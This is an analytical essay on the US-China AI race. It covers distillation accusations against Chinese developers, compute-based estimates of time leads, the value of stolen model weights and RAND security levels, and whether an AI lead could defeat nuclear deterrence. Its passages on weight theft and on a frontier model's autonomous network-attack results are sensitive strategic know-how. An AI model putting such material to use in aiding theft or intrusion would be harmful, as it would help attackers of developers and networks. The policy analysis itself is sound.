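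The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens would be well under one percent of the total. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training, as the experiment with Alibaba's model shows. Distillation could therefore be as important as the agencies think, but this can't be established from the number of tokens.

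Some of the agencies' dates are also wrong, or at least very loose. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the period the agencies describe. DeepSeek could have used these models for later versions, such as the R1 update of May 2025 or V3.2 that December, but distilling them can't explain how the original R1 caught up so quickly.

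The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible given the dates, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 less than six weeks later, so the data could have affected only the last part of training.

DeepSeek had denied the central charge a year before the advisory. When Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This denial covers only the original R1, not what DeepSeek or the other five companies did later.

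Followers can also benefit from American models without distilling them. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write its own software. If a follower can rent the leader's AI to do research, both sides' research speeds up from the same date, and the time lead shrinks. This access may become more valuable than distillation as AI does more of the research.

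### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its account, more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms that make the chips more productive. As AI takes over more of the research, better models also help to build their successors. It argues that Chinese developers have stayed close only by getting around export controls and using American models, and that closing both routes would let the lead grow.

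The United States has a large advantage in compute, about seven to one for chips delivered since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if the government tightened its controls.

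A rough calculation shows what such ratios could mean in months. Suppose both sides' compute grows fourfold a year, which is how fast Anthropic's spending on it is growing according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Suppose also that better software doubles what each chip can do every six months, the rate Sytsma used. Together these make each side's effective compute grow 16-fold a year. If the follower has equally good methods, then:

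time lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(16)

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Time lead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months |
| 11 | 10 months |
| 25 (Huawei's projected output against Nvidia's in 2026) | 14 months |
| 50 (the same in 2027) | 17 months |

A lead of three to seven months would correspond to the leader having only two to five times the follower's compute, so Chinese developers have done better than their share of compute would suggest. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months looks plausible if Chinese developers had to rely almost entirely on Chinese chips. Secret methods would lengthen the lead further. If the follower's software were six months out of date, the effect would be the same as halving its compute, adding three months to the lead. The calculation is crude because a country can concentrate its chips in one project, so its best model does not depend on the national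 total.

The same formula gives a constant time lead if the compute ratio stays constant. Compute alone can make the lead grow only if the ratio keeps rising, as Anthropic expects. Otherwise, any growth would have to come from feedback between AI and research.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. The policies it recommends would deprive its Chinese competitors of chips, stop them from training on its models, and promote American AI abroad. That is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who say a shortage of chips is holding them back, but these executives also have an interest, since they want to buy more chips.

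The main evidence against Anthropic's view is that the United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022, and the time lead has not clearly grown. Anthropic blames gaps in the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the controls do not prevent Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres in other countries. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a small lead can always be blamed on weak controls. A better test would be whether the lag grows after a particular route to the chips is closed.

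Another objection is that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. AISI's price comparison gives this some support. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, which may not reflect what the models cost to run. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes compute, so efficiency can't replace chips. The performance effect strengthens this reply, since a leader that learns an efficient method from a follower can apply it to more chips. But the leader gains nothing if the follower keeps the method secret, and Anthropic observes that Chinese developers are becoming less open.

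Export controls may also encourage China to build its own chip industry, by guaranteeing Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Anthropic points out that China was already subsidising chips heavily before the controls, and that its manufacturers still can't get the most advanced chipmaking machines. The forecast for Huawei supports Anthropic's argument over the next year or two, but is little help in predicting the 2030s. If China's chip industry no longer needed foreign machines by then, the United States would lose its main means of limiting China's compute.

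The compute gap also depends on who earns money from AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and it can't keep increasing that without more revenue or investment. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. He expects open-weight models to take a growing share of repetitive automated work, but thinks closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. If followers win this cheaper work, the leader will have less money for chips. If user feedback proves valuable, the leader will also have an advantage that followers can't easily copy through distillation.

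## What a thief gains from stolen model weights

A follower that stole the leader's weights would have the leader's best model and would not need to imitate it. The weights are the product of everything that went into training, including chips, data and methods. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. Running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could have produced more than 15 trillion tokens for the estimated cost of training.

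### What the weights contain and what they leave out

To use stolen weights, a thief needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. The thief can then train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how the thief uses it. The thief can also read the model's full reasoning, which companies often hide from paying users, and use that reasoning to train its own models.

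The thief doesn't get the leader's chips, staff, training data or next model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks the weights reveal little about how a company does its research, apart from the architecture. A model trained on the company's internal documents would be an exception, because the thief could ask it about them. Banerjee also suspects that anyone capable of stealing the weights has already stolen many of the company's algorithmic secrets.

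Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights give a thief a finished capability immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have improved all their later ones.

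A method is useful only to a thief with enough compute, data and engineers to apply it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, each year's new methods have recently tripled what a given amount of compute can achieve. Stealing a year's worth of methods would therefore be like tripling the thief's compute, which would help a large developer a lot but do almost nothing for a country without a large developer. Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because an employee can explain some of the most valuable ones in a short conversation, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes.

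### How much time a theft saves

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, has said that stealing a frontier model might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Banerjee thinks the value is often small. A thief could hardly make money by selling access to the model, because the original developer has lower costs and could release something better. And if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the thief could soon download something nearly as good.

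Stealing model weights saves a thief the time needed to get an equally good model another way, so the gain depends on the thief. Chinese developers have recently trailed released American models by about three to seven months, so a theft would save them months. It could save years for a country with no frontier developer. Such a country would immediately start falling behind again, but this matters little if it wants the model for one particular attack, which is the kind of misuse that worries Nevo most.

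Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also accepted in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. But in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he expects some models to cost billions of dollars or do very sensitive work, and considers those worth protecting even if most models are not. He also points out that most AI chips run finished models instead of training new ones, so it matters who has the best model to run.

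Theft matters most when the leader has an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of a model that makes research five times as fast. With enough chips, a thief could use it to do 30 months of research in six months. No open-weight model would be a substitute, and the thief could not distil the model because the leader would not be selling access to it.

If research is accelerating, a theft that saves little time can still close a large capability gap. In the earlier example of a race with r at 3, the follower was always 30 days behind, but by day 75 the leader's software was 14 times as good as the follower's. If the follower stole all of that software on day 75, it would save only 30 days but draw level. But if it took five days to get the stolen software working, the leader's software would by then be more than 13 times as good.

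### A toy example

Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model and its training code, and gets both working immediately. The two sides then have equally capable AI, but the follower has one eleventh of the leader's compute. Suppose also that the leader's AI doubles in capability every three months, and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. These numbers are illustrative.

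The thief's research speed, as a share of the leader's, is then:

s = √(1/11) = 0.30

After t months, the capability gap is:

gap = 2^((1 − s) × t/3)

After six months, the leader's AI is four times as capable as it was at the start and the thief's is 1.5 times as capable, so the leader's AI is 2.6 times as capable as the thief's. The thief has reached a level that the leader passed about four months earlier. At its current rate of progress, the thief would need another 14 months to reach the leader's present level.

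The table shows what happens if the thief's circumstances are different. In the rows without training code, the thief's own methods need twice as much compute for the same result.

| Thief's compute | What it steals | Speed relative to leader | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eleventh | Weights and code, once | 30% | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| One eleventh | Weights only, once | 21% | 3.0 | 8.9 |
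| One eleventh | Weights and code, again after 6 months | 30% | 2.6 until the second theft | 2.6 |
| Equal | Weights only, once | 71% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Equal | Weights and code, once | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Training code makes a fairly small difference to a thief with so few chips. Stealing again helps much more, because it closes the whole gap each time. A thief with as much compute as the leader needs to steal only once, as long as its methods stay as good as the leader's.

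Even a single theft gives the follower a lasting benefit here. If the follower was six months behind before the theft, the leader was four times ahead. Six months after the theft, the leader would be 2.6 times ahead, compared with about 10.5 times without it.

The example puts the follower at an unrealistic disadvantage by assuming that each side learns only from its own research. In the earlier calculation, where both sides had equally good methods, the same compute ratio gave a constant lead of ten months. Real followers also learn from the leader's publications and products, so the gap would probably grow more slowly than in the table. But a real thief would need time to get the model running on its own chips.

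### What Soviet spies saved

Soviet espionage against the American atomic bomb project also saved time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it would have taken one to two years longer without espionage.

By the summer of 1945, Moscow had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it. Building a copy still took four years, because the Soviet Union had no plutonium. It had to find and mine uranium, build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium, and build a plant to extract the plutonium. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union took two years and eight months to get from its first reactor to its first test, a month longer than the United States had taken.

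Materials could save as much time as secrets. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, thought that uranium found in defeated Germany had saved about a year.

A thief's supply of chips limits what they can do with stolen weights, much as the Soviet Union's capacity to produce uranium and plutonium limited what it could do with the stolen bomb design. But the design Fuchs supplied was more like a training method than a set of weights, because the Soviet Union still had to build the bomb. Stolen weights are a finished product that the thief can use at once on whatever chips they have. This makes them more useful at first than the bomb design was, but they lose their value sooner because AI models go out of date faster than bombs.

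### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, includes a theft of model weights. It is fiction, so it is not evidence of what would happen, but it contains an argument for why theft might help a follower only temporarily.

In the scenario AI 2027, an American company called OpenBrain leads a Chinese company called DeepCent by about six months. China could steal OpenBrain's Agent-1 model and speed up its own research by nearly 50 percent. But China's leaders expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. They can take a useful model now or wait for a better one that they might not be able to steal. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

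By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and moving at half its pace. The main reason given is a shortage of compute, as DeepCent has 10 percent of the world's supply and OpenBrain has 20 percent. But under the square-root rule from the toy example, half the compute would give DeepCent 71 percent of OpenBrain's pace. Either compute matters more than that rule implies, or much of the difference comes from OpenBrain's newer AI, which multiplies research speed by 25, while DeepCent's multiplies it by 10.

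DeepCent also has far more compute relative to the leader than the thief in the toy example. China has put almost all of its compute into one project, while OpenBrain has less than a third of the American total. If the thief in the toy example had half the leader's compute, the gap after six months would be only 1.5. So China may fall behind a single American company more slowly than a national compute ratio of seven or eleven to one would imply. The American government could combine American companies' compute in response, and in the scenario it draws up plans to do so.

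The argument depends heavily on there being only one theft. One of the writers has since said that a second theft was a toss-up. They left it out partly because OpenBrain could quickly make another attempt much slower, and partly because China was only two or three months behind and had less to gain. The last reason is not very convincing, because with AI making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25 times as fast, two months are worth about four years of progress at the human pace.

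In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario by the same group, AI Futures Project, the leader is only about a month ahead of its American competitors. China is more than six months behind when it steals the leader's model, so the theft would briefly put it ahead of those competitors. DeepCent plans to release the stolen model under a new name. Banerjee thinks a government would probably avoid this, because the original developer could easily recognise its model and exposure would harm the government's diplomatic relations.

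### Known thefts and company security

In 2024, RAND knew of one clear leak of a leading AI model, Meta's language model in 2023, and one arguable case, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both models ended up on the public internet, so neither leak gave one rival an advantage over the others.

In spring 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, which was then available only to selected companies. *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), an article citing Bloomberg, describes the breach as unsophisticated. The group could use the model, but there is no sign that it took the weights.

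No theft of a frontier model's weights by a government seems to have become public. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that already had a model's weights would have little reason to collect the model's answers on an industrial scale, so the accusation is some evidence that these companies had not stolen the weights of the models they were distilling.

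Intelligence agencies might steal a model and not share it with companies. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. So the lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened.

RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the budget that goes with each.

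| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and malicious employees | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

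In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected developers to need government help to reach it. Its experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at about SL2 in December 2024, partly because roughly 1,000 employees could work with the weights. Dean thought Google might have been at SL3. These are an outsider's estimates, now two years old. Dean expected the leading companies to reach SL3 during 2026, which would still leave them vulnerable to foreign intelligence agencies.

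Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can replace a company's researchers or has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its recommendations for the industry on its own. Its own plan is less specific, and includes ambitious research projects on security and closer monitoring of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier, stricter version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it could otherwise fall behind.

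The point at which Anthropic recommends SL4 may be close. METR found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI. This doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which refers to AI capabilities overall. But it suggests that companies may build models worth stealing for their research ability before they have the security to protect them.

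### Whether better security encourages racing

Better security protects a lead, but it could also make both sides race harder. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less bad. Suppose being the only country with a very capable AI is worth 10 points a month. A six-month lead is then worth 60 points if the weights are secure, but only 10 if the follower steals them after a month.

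Security can also let a leader slow down. A leader with a secure six-month lead could spend three months testing its model and still be ahead, while one that expected its weights to be stolen might hurry to use its advantage while it lasted. I expect security to encourage racing most when the two sides are nearly level, and to allow more caution once one is clearly ahead.

Protecting weights can also slow research. Brundage gives the hypothetical example of a measure that slows a company's research by 50 percent, which he says no company could accept. Over a year, the leader would lose six months of progress, about as much as China's lag. With a 10 percent slowdown, it would lose a little over a month. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, the 10 percent slowdown is worth accepting when it lowers the chance of a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. This calculation counts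 only the lead, so the case for security is stronger if the thief might also misuse the model.

Securing model weights may become less expensive. Brundage thinks companies and governments could share the work of developing better security, and should concentrate on protecting weights instead of trying to keep every method secret. Few employees need to handle the weights directly, so a company can restrict access to them without stopping people from using the model. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible safety agreement would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Such an agreement would reduce the cost of security and the pressure to race.

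### When a theft would change the race

A theft could be decisive if the thief's only disadvantage was a worse model. A follower with more chips than the leader, equally good methods and enough skilled staff would catch up through the theft and then overtake the leader. China is not in this position against the United States as a whole. A theft could also be decisive if the stolen model let the thief do something irreversible before the leader had a better one.

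If a thief had as much compute as the leader and equally good methods, stealing the leader's weights would make the two sides equal, and they could stay that way. A thief with fewer chips could get a similar result by stealing each new model soon after the leader finished it. But it would depend on the leader for every advance, and one improvement in the leader's security could end its access to new models.

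A follower only a few months behind would gain little by stealing a model the leader has already released. An unreleased model that speeds up research would be worth much more, even to a follower with a seventh or an eleventh of the leader's compute. The follower would briefly catch up, then fall behind again, but not as far as it would have been without the theft.

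## Whether a capability lead can overpower a nuclear-armed rival

Suppose a leader keeps its models secure and stays ahead. A rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten to destroy its cities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that sufficiently advanced AI would let its owner overcome even that threat, quickly and at little cost. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in June 2024, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. The argument has four premises:

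1. The lead in AI becomes large.
2. The leader turns it into weapons or wealth.
3. The rival cannot respond in time.
4. The leader can prevent nuclear retaliation, or endure it.

All four have to be true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 24 percent chance. The argument also assumes that the leader can control its own AI, and many people who expect equally fast progress doubt this.

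### How large the lead would have to be

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be worth as much as the coalition's.

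The leads measured so far are much shorter. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of normal progress. For seven months to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would equal 10 to 20 years of normal progress at the tenfold pace.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those who answered gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But they were predicting the pace of technology in general, and new weapons also have to be procured and produced.

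Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows only what a technological lead can do to an army. Aschenbrenner's other example is Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, 99 percent of which Israel and its allies intercepted. If all of them had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through at that rate.

### How fast better AI becomes usable power

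Anthropic argues that when a model gains a new ability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drones, a government can put it "onto the field in weeks, not years". This claim supports the company's case for tighter export controls because it makes even a brief Chinese lead look dangerous.

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that armed forces need years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months means almost nothing on the battlefield. It quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, who thinks most military AI programmes stall between the prototype and a system that people trust in operations. These programmes need clean data, secure computers and clear lines of authority, and they must work with older equipment that was not designed for AI. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

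A government may not have full use of the AI its own companies build, and a comparison of American and Chinese models would not show this limit. Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models on the American government's classified networks. It then refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

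Armed forces also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that they want their systems to work, and that AI is hard to test, which is a major obstacle to using it in critical systems. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, when it has improved. Robert Fulton offered the British navy a submarine about a century before Germany used submarines in the First World War.

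Anthropic's claim is most plausible for cyberattack and cyberdefence, because software needs no factory and runs on computers that people already have. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found it more capable than earlier frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

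About a month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Chance could explain some of that improvement, but Anthropic's partners already had the newer version. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. So conversion can happen within weeks, at least for this kind of work.

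The best-documented use of this lead was defensive. A leader that can repair its own software before a rival has an equally good model keeps that benefit after the rival catches up. The offensive value is harder to judge because the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, and a nuclear command network would be among the best protected in the world. The lead was also short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached the limit of the institute's tests too, and within about five months Z.ai had a model that could build complete attack tools.

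New weapons take longer to put into use than new software. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions before anyone can use it. People in different parts of an organisation disagree about those decisions, and better AI does not make their interests the same. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient, an improvement that may depend more on government than on AI.

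A leader could instead use its AI to make its economy outgrow the rival's. But greater wealth has given countries little control over nuclear-armed states, and North Korea is a more extreme case than Russia. Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do. To dominate such a state, a leader would have to use its wealth to build something that removed the nuclear threat.

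### Whether the rival can respond in time

For Winter-Levy, the critical question is how fast AI progress turns into an advantage compared with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the leader is faster, there will be a window during which the rival's nuclear forces are vulnerable. Its length is:

window = time the rival takes to notice + time it takes to respond − time the leader takes to build

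The numbers in this table are invented, and both sides' clocks start when the leader begins work.

| Leader's project | Rival notices after | Rival responds in | Leader builds in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large construction programme at today's pace | 1 year | 4 years | 5 years | None |
| The same, with AI speeding up construction | 1 year | 4 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| The same, against a rival with quick countermeasures | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | None |
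| Secret improvement in analysing intelligence | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 2.5 years |

Speeding up construction creates a window only if the rival responds slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which considers the problem from the American side, argues that countries generally take a very long time to modify the systems they rely on for strategic defence, so it might be impossible to keep ahead of an adversary whose science was accelerating. It also suggests that the United States could probably always keep an ability to retaliate by innovating constantly, at the risk of an arms race.

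Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the rival has the easier job, because many countermeasures, such as decoys, are cheap and don't require good AI. The rival also only has to create doubt, because the attacker needs to be nearly certain of success.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for the rival. The rival can see the leading state building thousands of interceptors, but it may not notice that the leading state has become much better at interpreting information it already collects. A partial precedent is the periods from the 1960s to the 1980s when the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. According to Winter-Levy, this advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

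An intelligence explosion might let the leader build a new military system in months. But Winter-Levy expects armed forces to change more slowly than the technology, since they would have to test the system, rewrite their plans and rehearse an operation that had to work without a mistake. A follower's own AI would also help it respond faster. If the leader used AI to find a weakness in the follower's forces, a follower only six months behind would have the same tools within six months and could use them to repair the weakness.

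### Whether the leader could prevent retaliation

Lalwani describes three ways to prevent retaliation: destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons, stop its government from ordering their use, or intercept the missiles it launches. The leader might combine them. AI could help with each, but Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all doubt that it could make any of them reliable.

Fearon's main reason is that nobody can realistically test a disarming strike. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and the first real trial would be in a war. If an attack had 1,000 essential steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the whole attack would succeed only 37 percent of the time. For it to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step would need to be 99.999 percent reliable. Backups would improve the odds, but planners still couldn't check their estimates against experience. AI might produce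 better simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were better or just misleading.

The rival would also try to make the simulations wrong. It could add decoys and use its own AI to make them more convincing. It could choose its movements by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict without information it cannot get. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the necessary information may be impossible for any computer.

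Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of concerns about American missile defence. Missile defence is also expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

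Cutting off the rival's government might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker couldn't rehearse a cyberattack on the real command network, because the rival might take the rehearsal for the start of a war. Lalwani adds that a president would have to decide whether to believe an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

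These arguments show more convincingly that an attacker would lack confidence than that an attack would fail. Fearon admits that some imaginable abilities, such as controlling the minds of a rival's leaders, would defeat any defence. He answers that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we allow AI to do anything, and that nobody should want their own government to have such power either. That is a reasonable rule for discussion, but it isn't evidence about what superintelligence could do. Fearon also writes that he can't see how AI could estimate the chance of success, but a believer in superintelligence will reply that people in 1900 couldn't have seen how to build a nuclear weapon.

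A leader that couldn't prevent retaliation might decide to attack anyway and endure it. Whether that would make sense depends partly on whether nuclear superiority matters, which is disputed. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think it doesn't, but American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Better AI can't settle this, since the answer depends on what a government is willing to lose and why it is fighting. Losing even one city would be an enormous sacrifice for an attack the leader didn't have to make.

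### Whether cheap interceptors would change the balance

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mostly matters of cost, which AI could reduce. It uses the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender spends $10 for every dollar spent on missiles. A rival can then overwhelm any defence by building more missiles.

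If the leader's AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, a rival that spent $1 billion on 1,000 extra missiles could force the leader to spend only $100 million on interceptors, instead of $10 billion. The rival could no longer protect itself by building more missiles.

The result depends heavily on what else changes. In the fourth row, the rival adds nine $10,000 decoys to each missile, and the leader can't tell them from warheads and fires twice at everything.

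| Rival's missile | Leader's interceptor | Other assumptions | Leader spends per dollar the rival spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | None | $10 |
| $1 million | $1 million | None | $1 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | None | $0.10 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | Nine decoys, two shots at each object | $1.83 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | Rival's costs fall too | $1 |

Pimpale's example needs the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the two sides level, as in the second row. The defender would then spend $1 instead of $10 for each dollar the attacker spends, which is still a large change, and a leader with a much bigger economy could afford to keep spending at that rate.

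The evidence for the price fall comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on sales and administration. If AI did all of this work for free, their costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. For a hundredfold reduction, the cost of making and launching rockets would also have to fall by about 97 percent. Pimpale replies that parts can become much cheaper too. A device that satellites use to work out which way they are facing, for example, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Most of the price covers design and testing, which mass production would spread over many more units. Some parts could therefore become ten or even fifty times cheaper, but this does not show that a whole defence system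 would.

Interceptors must be reliable as well as cheap. Pimpale's strongest point is that a defence need not stop a full attack if a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's weapons. If 20 warheads survive and the defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the leader has an 82 percent chance of losing no cities. But this assumes that interceptions fail independently. An undiscovered flaw or an unexpected decoy could make the whole defence fail at once, and the leader would have no realistic way to find out beforehand.

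Most of the disagreement is about whether the rival can respond in time. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the rival left its forces as they are, but expects the rival to change them. Pimpale accepts that a larger arsenal would protect the rival for a while, but expects the leader to outspend the rival eventually. Lalwani agrees that very fast AI progress could change the answer.

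If the follower gets equally good design tools seven months after the leader, its missiles and decoys will become cheaper seven months after the leader's interceptors do. A defence that takes five years to build would gain little from that head start. Pimpale's argument works only if the lead lasts for years or the leader can build in months what now takes years. Recent evidence supports neither condition, although an intelligence explosion followed by very fast industrial growth could bring about both. Even then, the leader would have to rely on an untested system to protect its cities.

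### What a lead could buy short of domination

A nuclear deterrent protects only what its owner would credibly risk nuclear war for. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They conclude that if deterrence survives, a country that loses the AI race could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power elsewhere. For instance, the United States probably could not threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so better conventional forces could decide the outcome there.

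This could be a large gain. A leader might win proxy wars, protect its partners more cheaply, or take territory that its rival cared about only moderately. Fearon compares such gains to those of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that once both sides have advanced AI, it will favour defenders, because attackers must expose themselves when they cross ground. In that case, a lead would be more useful for defending Taiwan than for invading it.

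Better cyber capabilities could give the leading state access to a rival's secrets, and perhaps let it disrupt the rival's communications early in a conventional war. That access might outlast a short lead if the rival doesn't discover it. Fearon also expects widespread hacking to make governments less sure that their own complicated operations will work. If both sides had this doubt, they might be slightly less willing to start a war.

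A leader can also influence other countries by deciding who gets its best AI and when. The companies that got Mythos Preview early, for instance, could repair their software before others had a comparable model. A government could offer allies similar early access in return for support on export controls or military bases, though its influence is limited wherever a free Chinese model is good enough. Anthropic expects the leading countries to shape the rules for AI, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

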